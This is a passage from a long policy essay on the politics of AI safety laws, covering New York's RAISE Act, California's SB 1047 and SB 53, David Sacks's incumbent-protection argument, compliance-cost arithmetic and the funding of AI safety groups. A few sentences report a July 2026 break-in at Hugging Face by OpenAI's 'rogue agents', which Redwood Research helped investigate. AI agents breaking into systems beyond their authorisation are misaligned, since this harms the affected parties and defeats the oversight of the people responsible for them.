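Hochul signed the act on 19 December under an agreement to amend it. The bill that followed in January would largely align it with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. Opposition had softened by the time she signed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support. Tech:NYC (2025) had said in June that the act would squander the state's position as a leader in AI, but in December its president thanked Hochul for "responsible and balanced AI policy" (Samuels, in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*).

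| Bill | Supporters | Opponents and critics |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anthropic; AI safety, labour and civil society groups | OpenAI; Silicon Valley Leadership Group; Chamber of Progress; unless amended, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce |
| RAISE Act | Signed version: OpenAI, Anthropic, Tech:NYC | June version: Tech:NYC, Andreessen Horowitz, CCIA, Engine and the open-source group AI Alliance |

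### Two readings of the opposition

On one reading, this record refutes Sacks. The companies he expected the rules to protect spent two years trying to block or weaken them. Their lobbyists often sided with the startups' representatives, which is hard to explain if a rule transfers business from one group to the other.

The other reading is that large companies oppose rules that bind them, then accept lighter ones they helped write. The history of SB 53 fits this well. In July 2024 Anthropic proposed that large developers publish safety plans of their own design, that the state not prescribe the contents, and that enforcement before any harm be limited mostly to whether developers were honest about their plans. It also wanted 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours. SB 53 does nearly all of this. It mainly leaves out the proposal that might have cost Anthropic the most, a share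 of the liability for a catastrophe if its plan fell short of best practice.

SB 53 follows many of the recommendations of a working group of academics that Newsom appointed after the veto, so it would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic wrote the law. But in both states, the companies objected to a strict bill, legislators weakened it, and at least some of the companies then called the weaker version sensible.

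The second reading is more convincing, but it doesn't support the incumbent-protection argument. Sacks complains that companies obtain heavy rules to keep others out, whereas here they obtained light ones. A duty to publish a document that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already publish does little to keep out new companies, and dropping the audits made it even less of a barrier. Scholars of regulation use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets its way by weakening rules. Both kinds of capture benefit incumbents at the public's expense, but if the problem is heavy rules, legislators should do less, whereas corrosive capture is a reason to resist the companies and do more.

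Experts on AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a paper cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews as a way that companies gain influence, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. Because the study reports the concerns of 17 well-placed people, it cannot measure how often such capture happens.

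Writers who distrust regulation disagree about how likely safety rules are to protect the largest AI companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is unusually prone to regulatory capture because it changes fast, companies know far more than officials do, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. It cites Thomas Metcalf's paper in *AI & Society* for these three conditions. The argument supports Sacks's premise that officials will depend on the leading companies, but it doesn't show what those companies will ask for.

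*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. Large technology firms have more often exploited rules that already existed. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry, could use a regulator to protect themselves from AI altogether. This would also be capture of the kind Stigler described, but it would not protect AI companies such as OpenAI.

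### OpenAI changes its mind

The best evidence for Sacks came in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. The request followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident did not trigger the law, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Wiener called this gap in the law a mistake, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

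OpenAI now wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure them better throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such requirements could create a moat. Smaller developers would need more staff, monitoring software and review committees. OpenAI had already done much of this work for its own models, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

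Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it fits Sacks's account better than anything OpenAI did over SB 1047. But the request also has an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's own models had just shown that the old law was inadequate. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary and that "both of those statements can exist at the same time". SB 53's main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If the new duties had the same threshold, the rivals facing higher costs would be companies such as Google and Meta. The smaller firms Kimura had in mind would face those costs only if legislators later extended the law to them.

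OpenAI's position on state laws was changing more generally. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, describes the company negotiating over a California chatbot law that could set a national standard. The second reading would predict this shift, because a company that expects regulation whatever it does has good reason to help draft the rules rather than oppose them.

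### What a fixed cost does

Whatever the companies want, a rule could still favour the largest of them by accident. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year, regardless of size. As a share of revenue, the burden is

share = fixed cost ÷ revenue.

A compliance cost of $2 million would be a negligible 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a startup with $10 million, which might determine whether the startup survives. This thousandfold difference is the core of Sacks's case, and it would be a decisive objection to a law that applied to companies of every size.

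With a threshold like SB 1047's, the law would cover only developers that spend more than $100 million on training a model. The companies below are invented.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Largest training run | Burden with no threshold | Burden with a $100 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | $10 million | $1 million | 20% | 0 |
| Second-tier developer | $100 million | $150 million | 2% | 2% |
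| Market leader | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The small startup pays nothing directly. The largest share falls on the second-tier developer, which has raised enough money to train a serious model but does not yet have many customers. Its burden is a hundred times the leader's. This is the company Sacks's argument applies to, and it matters for competition because it is more likely to challenge OpenAI than a startup with a million-dollar model.

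A training threshold does nothing to limit the burden as a share of revenue, since a company can spend $150 million on a model before it has sold anything. A revenue threshold does limit it. Under SB 53's $500 million line, the worst case for a fixed $2 million cost is

$2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4 percent.

Under SB 53, the second-tier developer in the table would avoid the main duties and owe only the short report. A company just over the line would still pay 0.4 percent of its revenue, twenty times the leader's share, but few investors would give up on it over that amount. On this point SB 53 is clearly better designed than SB 1047, and anyone who objected to SB 1047 mainly because of its effect on challengers ought to have preferred it.

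The example also assumes that the whole cost is fixed. Some of it is, such as writing a safety plan or paying a compliance officer. Testing and monitoring grow with the model. If testing takes 5 percent of the cost of training, which is within Calvin's estimate, and the fixed cost is still $2 million, then the second-tier developer spends

5% + ($2 million ÷ $150 million) ≈ 6.3 percent

of its training budget on compliance, while the leader spends 5.2 percent. With the fixed cost alone, the smaller company's share would have been nearly seven times the leader's. With both, it is about 1.2 times. The more of the money that goes into real testing, the less the rule favours size. Paperwork that makes nobody safer also does the most for incumbents.

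Good cost figures would help settle the matter, but the companies have mostly described their costs in words. Anthropic told the Assembly in 2024 that it had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to train a $100 million model. It added that Magic, a startup writing AI for programmers, had voluntarily adopted a similar policy, so at least one small developer thought it could manage the paperwork. In 2026, OpenAI said that its new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and meaningful amounts of computing power, and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". That sounds far more expensive than $2 million, though much of the cost probably grows with the amount of research a company does. Both companies had a reason to say what they did, since Anthropic was negotiating over a bill that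 it might support and OpenAI was explaining itself after an accident.

Penalties can favour large companies too. SB 1047 would have imposed larger fines for larger models, but SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. The penalty therefore deters the largest companies least, a result of the industry's lobbying that should bother both sides of the debate.

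### Startups that build on other people's models

Most AI startups rent a large model from a company such as OpenAI or download an open one instead of training their own, so a law can affect them through its effect on their suppliers.

For a startup that rents a model, the effect is tiny. If a leader with $10 billion in revenue raised its prices just enough to recover the $2 million, a customer who spends $100,000 a year would pay $20 more. A startup that relies on an open model has more to lose, even though the law does not cover it, because the publisher might withhold the next version. Suppose the startup spends $50,000 a year on computers to run an open model and would have to pay $150,000 for a comparable closed one. Losing the open model would cost it $100,000 a year, or 5,000 times as much as the price rise. Even if the law raised the chance of that loss by only 10 percentage points,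 the expected cost would be $10,000 a year.

These numbers are made up, but they show why a $100 million threshold could not fully resolve Mozilla's and Meta's objection. The strength of that objection depends on how much a law deters publishers from releasing models. The AI Alliance said that the June version of the RAISE Act would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York, because developers would be liable for uses they could not control. But the bill did not hold companies liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model, as National Law Review points out, and many startups do this. SB 53 gives publishers much less reason to worry, because it requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but does not prescribe a standard for releasing a model.

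Companies that release open models also have their own reasons to stop. In July 2025, before either state's law was signed, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He cited safety, but Meta was also spending enormous sums on models it might prefer to sell. If startups lose their supply of free American models, it will be hard to tell how much of the loss regulation caused.

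### The lesson of European privacy law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison because economists have measured what followed. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining relative to the rest.

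Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found something similar in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which examined 4.1 million phone apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half.

Both results support Sacks's argument. The GDPR helped Google, at least for a while, even though nobody designed it to and Google had to comply with it like everyone else. The websites seem to have dropped small suppliers largely out of legal caution. Similar caution could also limit the release of open models, since Meta's lawyers might advise against publishing a model even where the law allows it.

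But the GDPR comparison has limits. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted among advertising suppliers, whom regulators watched most closely. Some of the apps that vanished may have had little value. More importantly, the GDPR applies to a two-person app developer as well as to Google, with only modest relief for small firms, so it is good evidence of what happens when a law has no real threshold. SB 1047 and SB 53 both had thresholds, and most of Sacks's case against them depends on legislators lowering those thresholds later.

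California will have a chance to do so soon. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions that decide which developers SB 53 covers. The legislature would have to vote for any change. Ziosi et al. (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Sacks's theory predicts that the revenue threshold will gradually fall towards startups, but lobbying raised it from $100 million to $500 million while SB 53 was before the legislature.

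## Money on both sides of the dispute

On the All-In Podcast of 31 May 2025, Sacks focused on who was funding the people who asked for AI safety rules, and said little about what the rules would cost a startup. He argued that a few rich donors close to effective altruism finance many organizations that look separate but share the same views and often the same people, which makes the opinion of a few look like wide concern. He called this an "elaborate network of front organizations".

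Sacks named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, as the main funder. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Sacks tied Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive. He also tied it to the Biden administration, because two of that administration's senior AI officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had joined Anthropic. He thought they all wanted "global compute governance", meaning international control over the chips that AI needs. He wanted Republicans to know that the money came from a "hardcore leftist". The Trump administration's allies in Congress were then trying to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and Anthropic was lobbying against that effort.

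The other hosts added to this. Calacanis put the donors' spending at $1.6 billion, citing AI Panic, a newsletter by communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Palihapitiya noted that Anthropic's staff could sell shares when the company raised money, and thought that getting rich while holding a worldview would make them hold it more firmly. Friedberg said that any great change leaves a vacuum, that people who think they are wiser than everyone else rush to fill it, and that fear is a great way of getting into power. His explanation doesn't depend on donors, and it would also apply to investors who go to Washington to shape AI policy.

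### Older than the slogan

Much of Sacks's material dated from 2023. That October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Three senators who worked on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had just published a licensing plan, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

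Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon's website listed the fellows and where they worked, and Politico's reporters used it as a source. But a senator who took on a Horizon fellow might not have known who was funding the fellow, and Horizon's director did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that seemed independent.

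The academics who criticized the network in 2023 wanted tougher rules on AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from systems that already discriminated against people or invaded their privacy. She also thought a licensing regime would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks repeats the criticism of the donors and the worry about incumbents but leaves out the demand for rules on present harms. Others still make the original criticism. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that the focus on human survival looks neutral but directs attention away from immediate effects that are harder to quantify.

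That December, Weiss-Blatt published *2023* in Techdirt, a review of what she called the year of AI panic. She reported that effective altruist organizations had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014, mostly through Open Philanthropy. She also wrote that Musk had provided nearly 90 percent of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the six-month pause. On the show in 2025, Sacks named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, but left out Musk, who is a friend of the hosts.

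In May 2025 the hosts were discussing an "AI existential risk industrial complex", a phrase based on the title of Weiss-Blatt's article. By November Sacks had shortened it to the "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He had also broadened the claim, arguing that the donors' "propaganda money" was the reason so many Americans distrusted AI.

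The dispute spread to journalism and social media at about the same time. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* pointed to The Argument, a centre-left outlet that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and later published pieces critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", so its connection to the AI coverage is loose. The evidence on social media is stronger. *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, in TWiST Ticker, the newsletter of Calacanis's other show, summarized a Washington Post investigation into safety groups that were working with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligence. By 2026 there was an organized campaign to change public opinion, whether or not "Doomer Industrial Complex" is a fair name for it.

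### One billion dollars or 1.6 billion

Weiss-Blatt's half a billion covers the years up to 2023. She drew on the funders' own websites and on public databases of donations, which is an odd way to uncover a secret network but a sensible way to add up grants. Coefficient Giving has since published totals for its work on technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training and supporting people to enter the field. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* it reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Together these make

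$500 million + $168 million + $351 million ≈ $1.02 billion

by the end of 2025. The sum leaves out what other donors gave after 2023. When Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's later figure of more than $1 billion in November 2025, he was therefore about right.

The $1.6 billion that Calacanis gave six months earlier is much harder to reach. If Coefficient spread its 2025 commitments evenly over the year, it had made about $146 million of them by the end of May, for a running total of $814 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, with $150 million since 2019, and Longview Philanthropy with $198 million towards reducing AI risk. Tallinn was an early employee of Skype. Adding both sums in full, even though Weiss-Blatt had already counted some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, gives

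$814 million + $150 million + $198 million ≈ $1.16 billion.

The higher figure may include something wider, such as work on pandemics, or grants that donors promised and never paid.

Anyone repeating the claim now could cite a larger figure, because Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so AI accounted for about a third of that year's giving at most.

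Bankman-Fried played a smaller part in this than the slogan implies. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His earlier grants helped build the field, but he had no money to fund the warnings of 2023 or anything later.

### What the grants paid for

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | Work on AI safety |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million and $42 million | By 2019, and 2021 | Running a technology think tank |
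| Horizon Institute | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Salaries of the first fellows |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million and $1.9 million | Late 2022 and October 2023 | The later grant was for general support |
| RAND Corporation | $5.5 million and $10 million | April and May 2023 | Research on AI risk and on biosecurity |
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million | November 2025 | Research on controlling AI systems |

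These are all grants from Open Philanthropy or, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, and "propaganda" is a poor description of most of them. The grant to Redwood Research, about a tenth of Coefficient's AI total for 2025, paid for technical work. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI probably would not have invited Redwood in if it regarded Redwood as a front for its critics.

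Sacks has a better case on the think tanks. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, a RAND researcher named Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman said that the plan was unfinished and that the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. That September, Alstott testified to a Senate panel about AI and biological weapons, and Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". In Washington, the money paid for people with the time to write a detailed proposal and got them a hearing once they had written it.

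Money also affected who did the work. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while adding that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. A funder can influence research without dictating its conclusions by choosing researchers who already care about the subject.

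Selection of this kind should make a reader discount the number of people giving a warning. Suppose that an expert is twice as likely to publish an alarming report if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Ten reports by experts who reached their views independently would multiply the odds of danger by

2^10 = 1,024.

If all ten experts relied on a single judgement that their donor shared, the reports would only double the odds. If the donor would have found ten alarmed authors whatever the truth, the reports would leave the odds unchanged, so they would not be evidence that AI is dangerous or that it is safe. Someone who distrusts every paper that Open Philanthropy paid for still needs other evidence to answer the same question, such as tests by people with different backers.

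Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, defended outside funding for fellows on practical grounds. He said that government offices ought to have their own permanent experts on new technology, in large part so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Until they do, somebody outside has to pay. The arrangement is common, as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund technical fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought that fellows should not work at all on issues in which their funders have an interest. That rule would be sensible, and it would apply equally to fellows funded by an industry that wants less regulation.

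### The sponsors of SB 1047

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had the closest links to these donors of any group that sponsored California's bill. The centre behind it received $6.5 million from FTX in 2022 and $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late that year. The managers of FTX's bankruptcy later went to court for records of FTX's payments. Weiss-Blatt wrote that Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the centre's funds, whereas *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts its share at nearly half of operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. The two figures may cover different periods.

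Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reproduces the text of a $1,866,559 grant meant to support the centre for about a year while Open Philanthropy withdrew its funding, so the money was due to run out at about the time of the SB 1047 veto. The grant went to the research centre, not its campaigning arm. Still, general support frees up other money, and the grant's description of the centre's work includes advocacy.

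The other two sponsors fit the theory less well. Encode Justice was a youth organization, and Economic Security Project Action was a progressive nonprofit that mainly wanted the public computing cluster. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, largely because its members feared that AI would copy their voices and take their work. Some of these allies had little interest in extinction risk, and none of them got their dislike of technology companies from Moskovitz.

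### The donors' stake in Anthropic

The donors do have financial ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021, and Tallinn was another early investor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the two men as the safety movement's "most influential donors". When Politico described the network in 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had just become a trustee of the body that helps to govern the company. Sacks's claim that Karnofsky still handed out all the money was out of date, since Open Philanthropy had had a different chief executive since 2023. But Karnofsky had by then taken a job at Anthropic, so the tie was closer than Sacks made it sound.

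Moskovitz told Politico that any returns on his investment in Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy, and a spokesman said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. If Moskovitz keeps his promise, a rise in Anthropic's value will not make him richer, though it will give him more to donate to the causes he favours. The pledge addresses concerns about greed, but influence can also be a motive, and the pledge does not answer Sacks's complaint that a few people want to decide how the world governs AI.

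The ties also did not produce a common policy. While Alstott at RAND was promoting licences, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them in June 2023 because licensing "looks like picking winners". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that rules aimed at the most capable models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller companies an advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who had helped write Biden's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, thought such rules would give the leading companies an advantage. Levine was right about rules with a high threshold, as long as the threshold stays high, but he was too optimistic about a company that has only just crossed it.

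Anthropic's employees could make the conflict much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. A payout of 10 percent a year would be $37 billion. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and will probably be one of the two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

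He may be right today. But if most of the money for examining AI companies comes from people whose wealth depends on those companies' share prices, the examiners will have a problem that Moskovitz's Facebook fortune did not create. TNW points out that a fall in the shares would cut the budget for scrutiny just when the case for it was growing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that groups hoping for these donations remember that FTX's bankruptcy led to demands for the return of grants. One interviewee did not expect that to happen with shares that employees had earned legitimately.

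### Replies to the network theory

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and believes it could kill everyone, answered the May 2025 episode at length. He mainly objected that the hosts had treated several different groups as one conspiracy. People who worry about job losses, people who worry about biased software, supporters of controls on chip exports and people who fear extinction often have little to do with one another. Many in the last group were angry with Anthropic because, in their view, it had got SB 1047 weakened, then declined to endorse it, and avoided talking about extinction in public. Mowshowitz denied that Anthropic or Open Philanthropy wanted to pause AI development. Anthropic had also hired Republicans for its policy staff, not only former Biden officials.

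The evidence on licensing and SB 1047 supports his side of the disagreements. His account of the hosts' motives is less well supported. He was "very confident" that they knew some of their claims were false, but he could not know their motives any better than they could know Dario Amodei's. He gave them credit for agreeing that the risk of extinction was real and offered to talk to them, on the show or in private.

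Mowshowitz also objected to the word "astroturf", which means a paid campaign that pretends to be a popular one. He wrote that Americans are worried about AI in every survey, although it is seldom the issue they care about most. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. During the fight over SB 1047, a supporter and an opponent of the bill agreed on neutral wording for a poll question, and Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

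These polls show that the worry is widespread, but Sacks could agree and say that the donors created it. He cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index, which published the figures in 2025, also gave 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands, and the donors have focused far less on either country than on Washington. The American figure had also risen by four points since 2022, while the donors were spending more than ever, so if they were trying to spread pessimism, they had little success.

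Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. The TWiST Ticker also noted that the influencers' messages were not about AI taking people's jobs. Sacks treats warnings about jobs as part of the same campaign, partly because Amodei warns about both job losses and extinction. But a truck driver who expects a robot to replace him could have got the idea from Calacanis, who said on the May episode that nobody would be driving a cab for a living in ten years.

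Berger told Smith that his organization became interested in AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed a lot weirder, and that Berger himself had been a bit sceptical. People in the field already held their concerns in 2015, before the grants. The grants amplified their existing warnings by allowing them to work full time, hire staff and be heard in Congress.

### Sacks's own investments

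All four hosts invest in startups, which tend to benefit from the cheap models and light regulation the hosts usually recommend. That interest should count against them by the standard Sacks applies to Moskovitz.

Sacks's case is more serious because he held public office. Federal law bars an official from working on matters that affect his investments unless the government grants a waiver, which it can do if the holdings are too small to be likely to affect his work. The White House gave Sacks a waiver for crypto in March 2025 and another for AI later that year. According to the crypto waiver, he and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, at least $85 million of which was his.

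Sacks kept many other investments. In an investigation published on 30 November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures. At least 449 of them, or 63 percent, were in companies that had ties to AI and could benefit from his policies. Fortune headlined its newsletter the next day "It's good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar". Sacks called the investigation a "nothing burger" and said his side had refuted the reporters' accusations in detail before publication. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money.

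The number of holdings may overstate Sacks's financial interest in AI. He held many of them through Craft's funds, so his share of a given company could be very small, and by 2025 almost any software company could claim a tie to AI. But such a portfolio gains from policies that help AI startups in general, even if none of his decisions was aimed at a particular company. Unlike Moskovitz, he did not promise to give the profits away. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in an AI company during the fight over SB 1047 after opponents called it a conflict of interest.

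None of this makes Sacks wrong about licences. He invested in startups long before he became an official, and someone who spends a career with small companies may sincerely come to think that rules hurt them. Moskovitz has spent more than a decade among people who fear AI, and he may have come to his views just as sincerely. In both cases the money is a reason to check their claims more carefully and to require disclosure. Sacks rightly faces stricter legal requirements, because an official can act for the government, while a donor can only try to persuade it.

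### Money for elections

By late 2025 both sides were putting money directly into politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes most state regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

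Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar a few weeks earlier, had recently launched his own AI super PAC.

Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that industry lobbyists were massively outspending everyone worried about AI. He was right about these early commitments to election groups, where the industry's were about five times as large. Counting all donations to AI safety changes the comparison greatly, because Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 was more than three times what Leading the Future started with. But most of that money went to research and training, and American law forbids charities to campaign for or against candidates. Sacks's figure of $1 billion is therefore a poorer guide to the safety movement's strength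 in an election than Leading the Future's $100 million is to the industry's.

Some company money also supports the safety side. Anthropic pays to promote regulation, and OpenAI has money on both sides. OpenAI's foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 and lists "AI resilience" as one of its main areas, while OpenAI's president has helped pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote a safety law.

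## What the argument had to do with Sacks's appointment

On 5 December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks, the best-known proponent of the incumbent-protection argument, as his adviser on AI. The argument may have won Sacks the job, but there is less evidence for this than for two other possibilities. It may have helped to make him acceptable to a coalition that included both technology investors and people who distrusted big technology companies. Or it may have had little to do with the choice and still have guided what he did in office.

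### The fundraiser and the interview

Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order well before Sacks publicly supported him. He began signalling this soon after Biden signed the order in October 2023, according to Fortune (2024). That December he told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", The Washington Times (2024) reported. He presented the promise as a matter of free speech and did not mention incumbents. Sacks spent part of 2023 helping two of Trump's rivals, Ron DeSantis and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

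Sacks publicly changed sides when he and Palihapitiya hosted a fundraiser for Trump on 6 June 2024. They held it at Sacks's house in Pacific Heights, a mostly liberal neighbourhood, according to Covering Companies' *Crypto's Comeback* (2024). NBC Connecticut's *Trump heads to tech fundraiser in San Francisco* reports that some guests paid $300,000, and the Hoover Institution (2024) put the top price at $500,000 a couple. A campaign official announced that the event raised $12 million, which forty guests could have covered at $300,000 each. So few donors would fit the description in Gulf Today's *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in* (2024) of a "small but powerful group of defectors" in a region whose entrepreneurs overwhelmingly supported Democrats.

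JD Vance and Doug Burgum, who both hoped to become Trump's running mate, attended the San Francisco fundraiser, as did the Winklevoss twins, who own a crypto exchange (Ladden-Hall (2024), *Trump Pitches His MAGA Machine to Tech Bros at San Francisco Fundraiser*). One guest, the technology executive Trevor Traina, told Reuters that Trump had said he would be "the crypto president". Regulators had been examining the industry more closely since several large crypto firms went bankrupt in 2022, according to Shepparton News, an Australian paper that carried the story.

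The Hoover Institution called the dinner a "political marriage of convenience", because the campaign needed money and technology leaders wanted a change of course in Washington. It compared the dinner to September 1992, when disenchanted Republican executives led by John Sculley of Apple backed Bill Clinton. So technology executives had changed parties before without any dispute over AI.

Trump appeared on All-In two weeks after the dinner. He told the hosts that he loved Sacks's house, which had made "the biggest impression", Fortune (2024) reported that July. He also brought up AI, which he said he had been discussing with "David". He recalled that "a lot of geniuses from Silicon Valley" had told him at the dinner that they would need electricity on a scale nobody had ever experienced to lead in AI. He then complained that windmills kill birds and could not supply that much electricity.

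Gizmodo's *Donald Trump Spews Word Salad About AI During All-In Podcast* is hostile, but the remarks it quotes are the best evidence of what Trump learned about AI at the fundraiser. In them, he recalled a request for power stations. The guests may also have complained about regulation, but he didn't mention it.

The hosts also obtained a promise on immigration. When Calacanis asked Trump to make it easier to bring in "the best and brightest", Trump said every foreign graduate of an American college should automatically get a green card (Ibssa, Walsh and Kim, 2024, *Trump announces new role for his administration*). This mattered to AI companies, which recruit many engineers from abroad, but it had nothing to do with licences.

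### The platform and the convention

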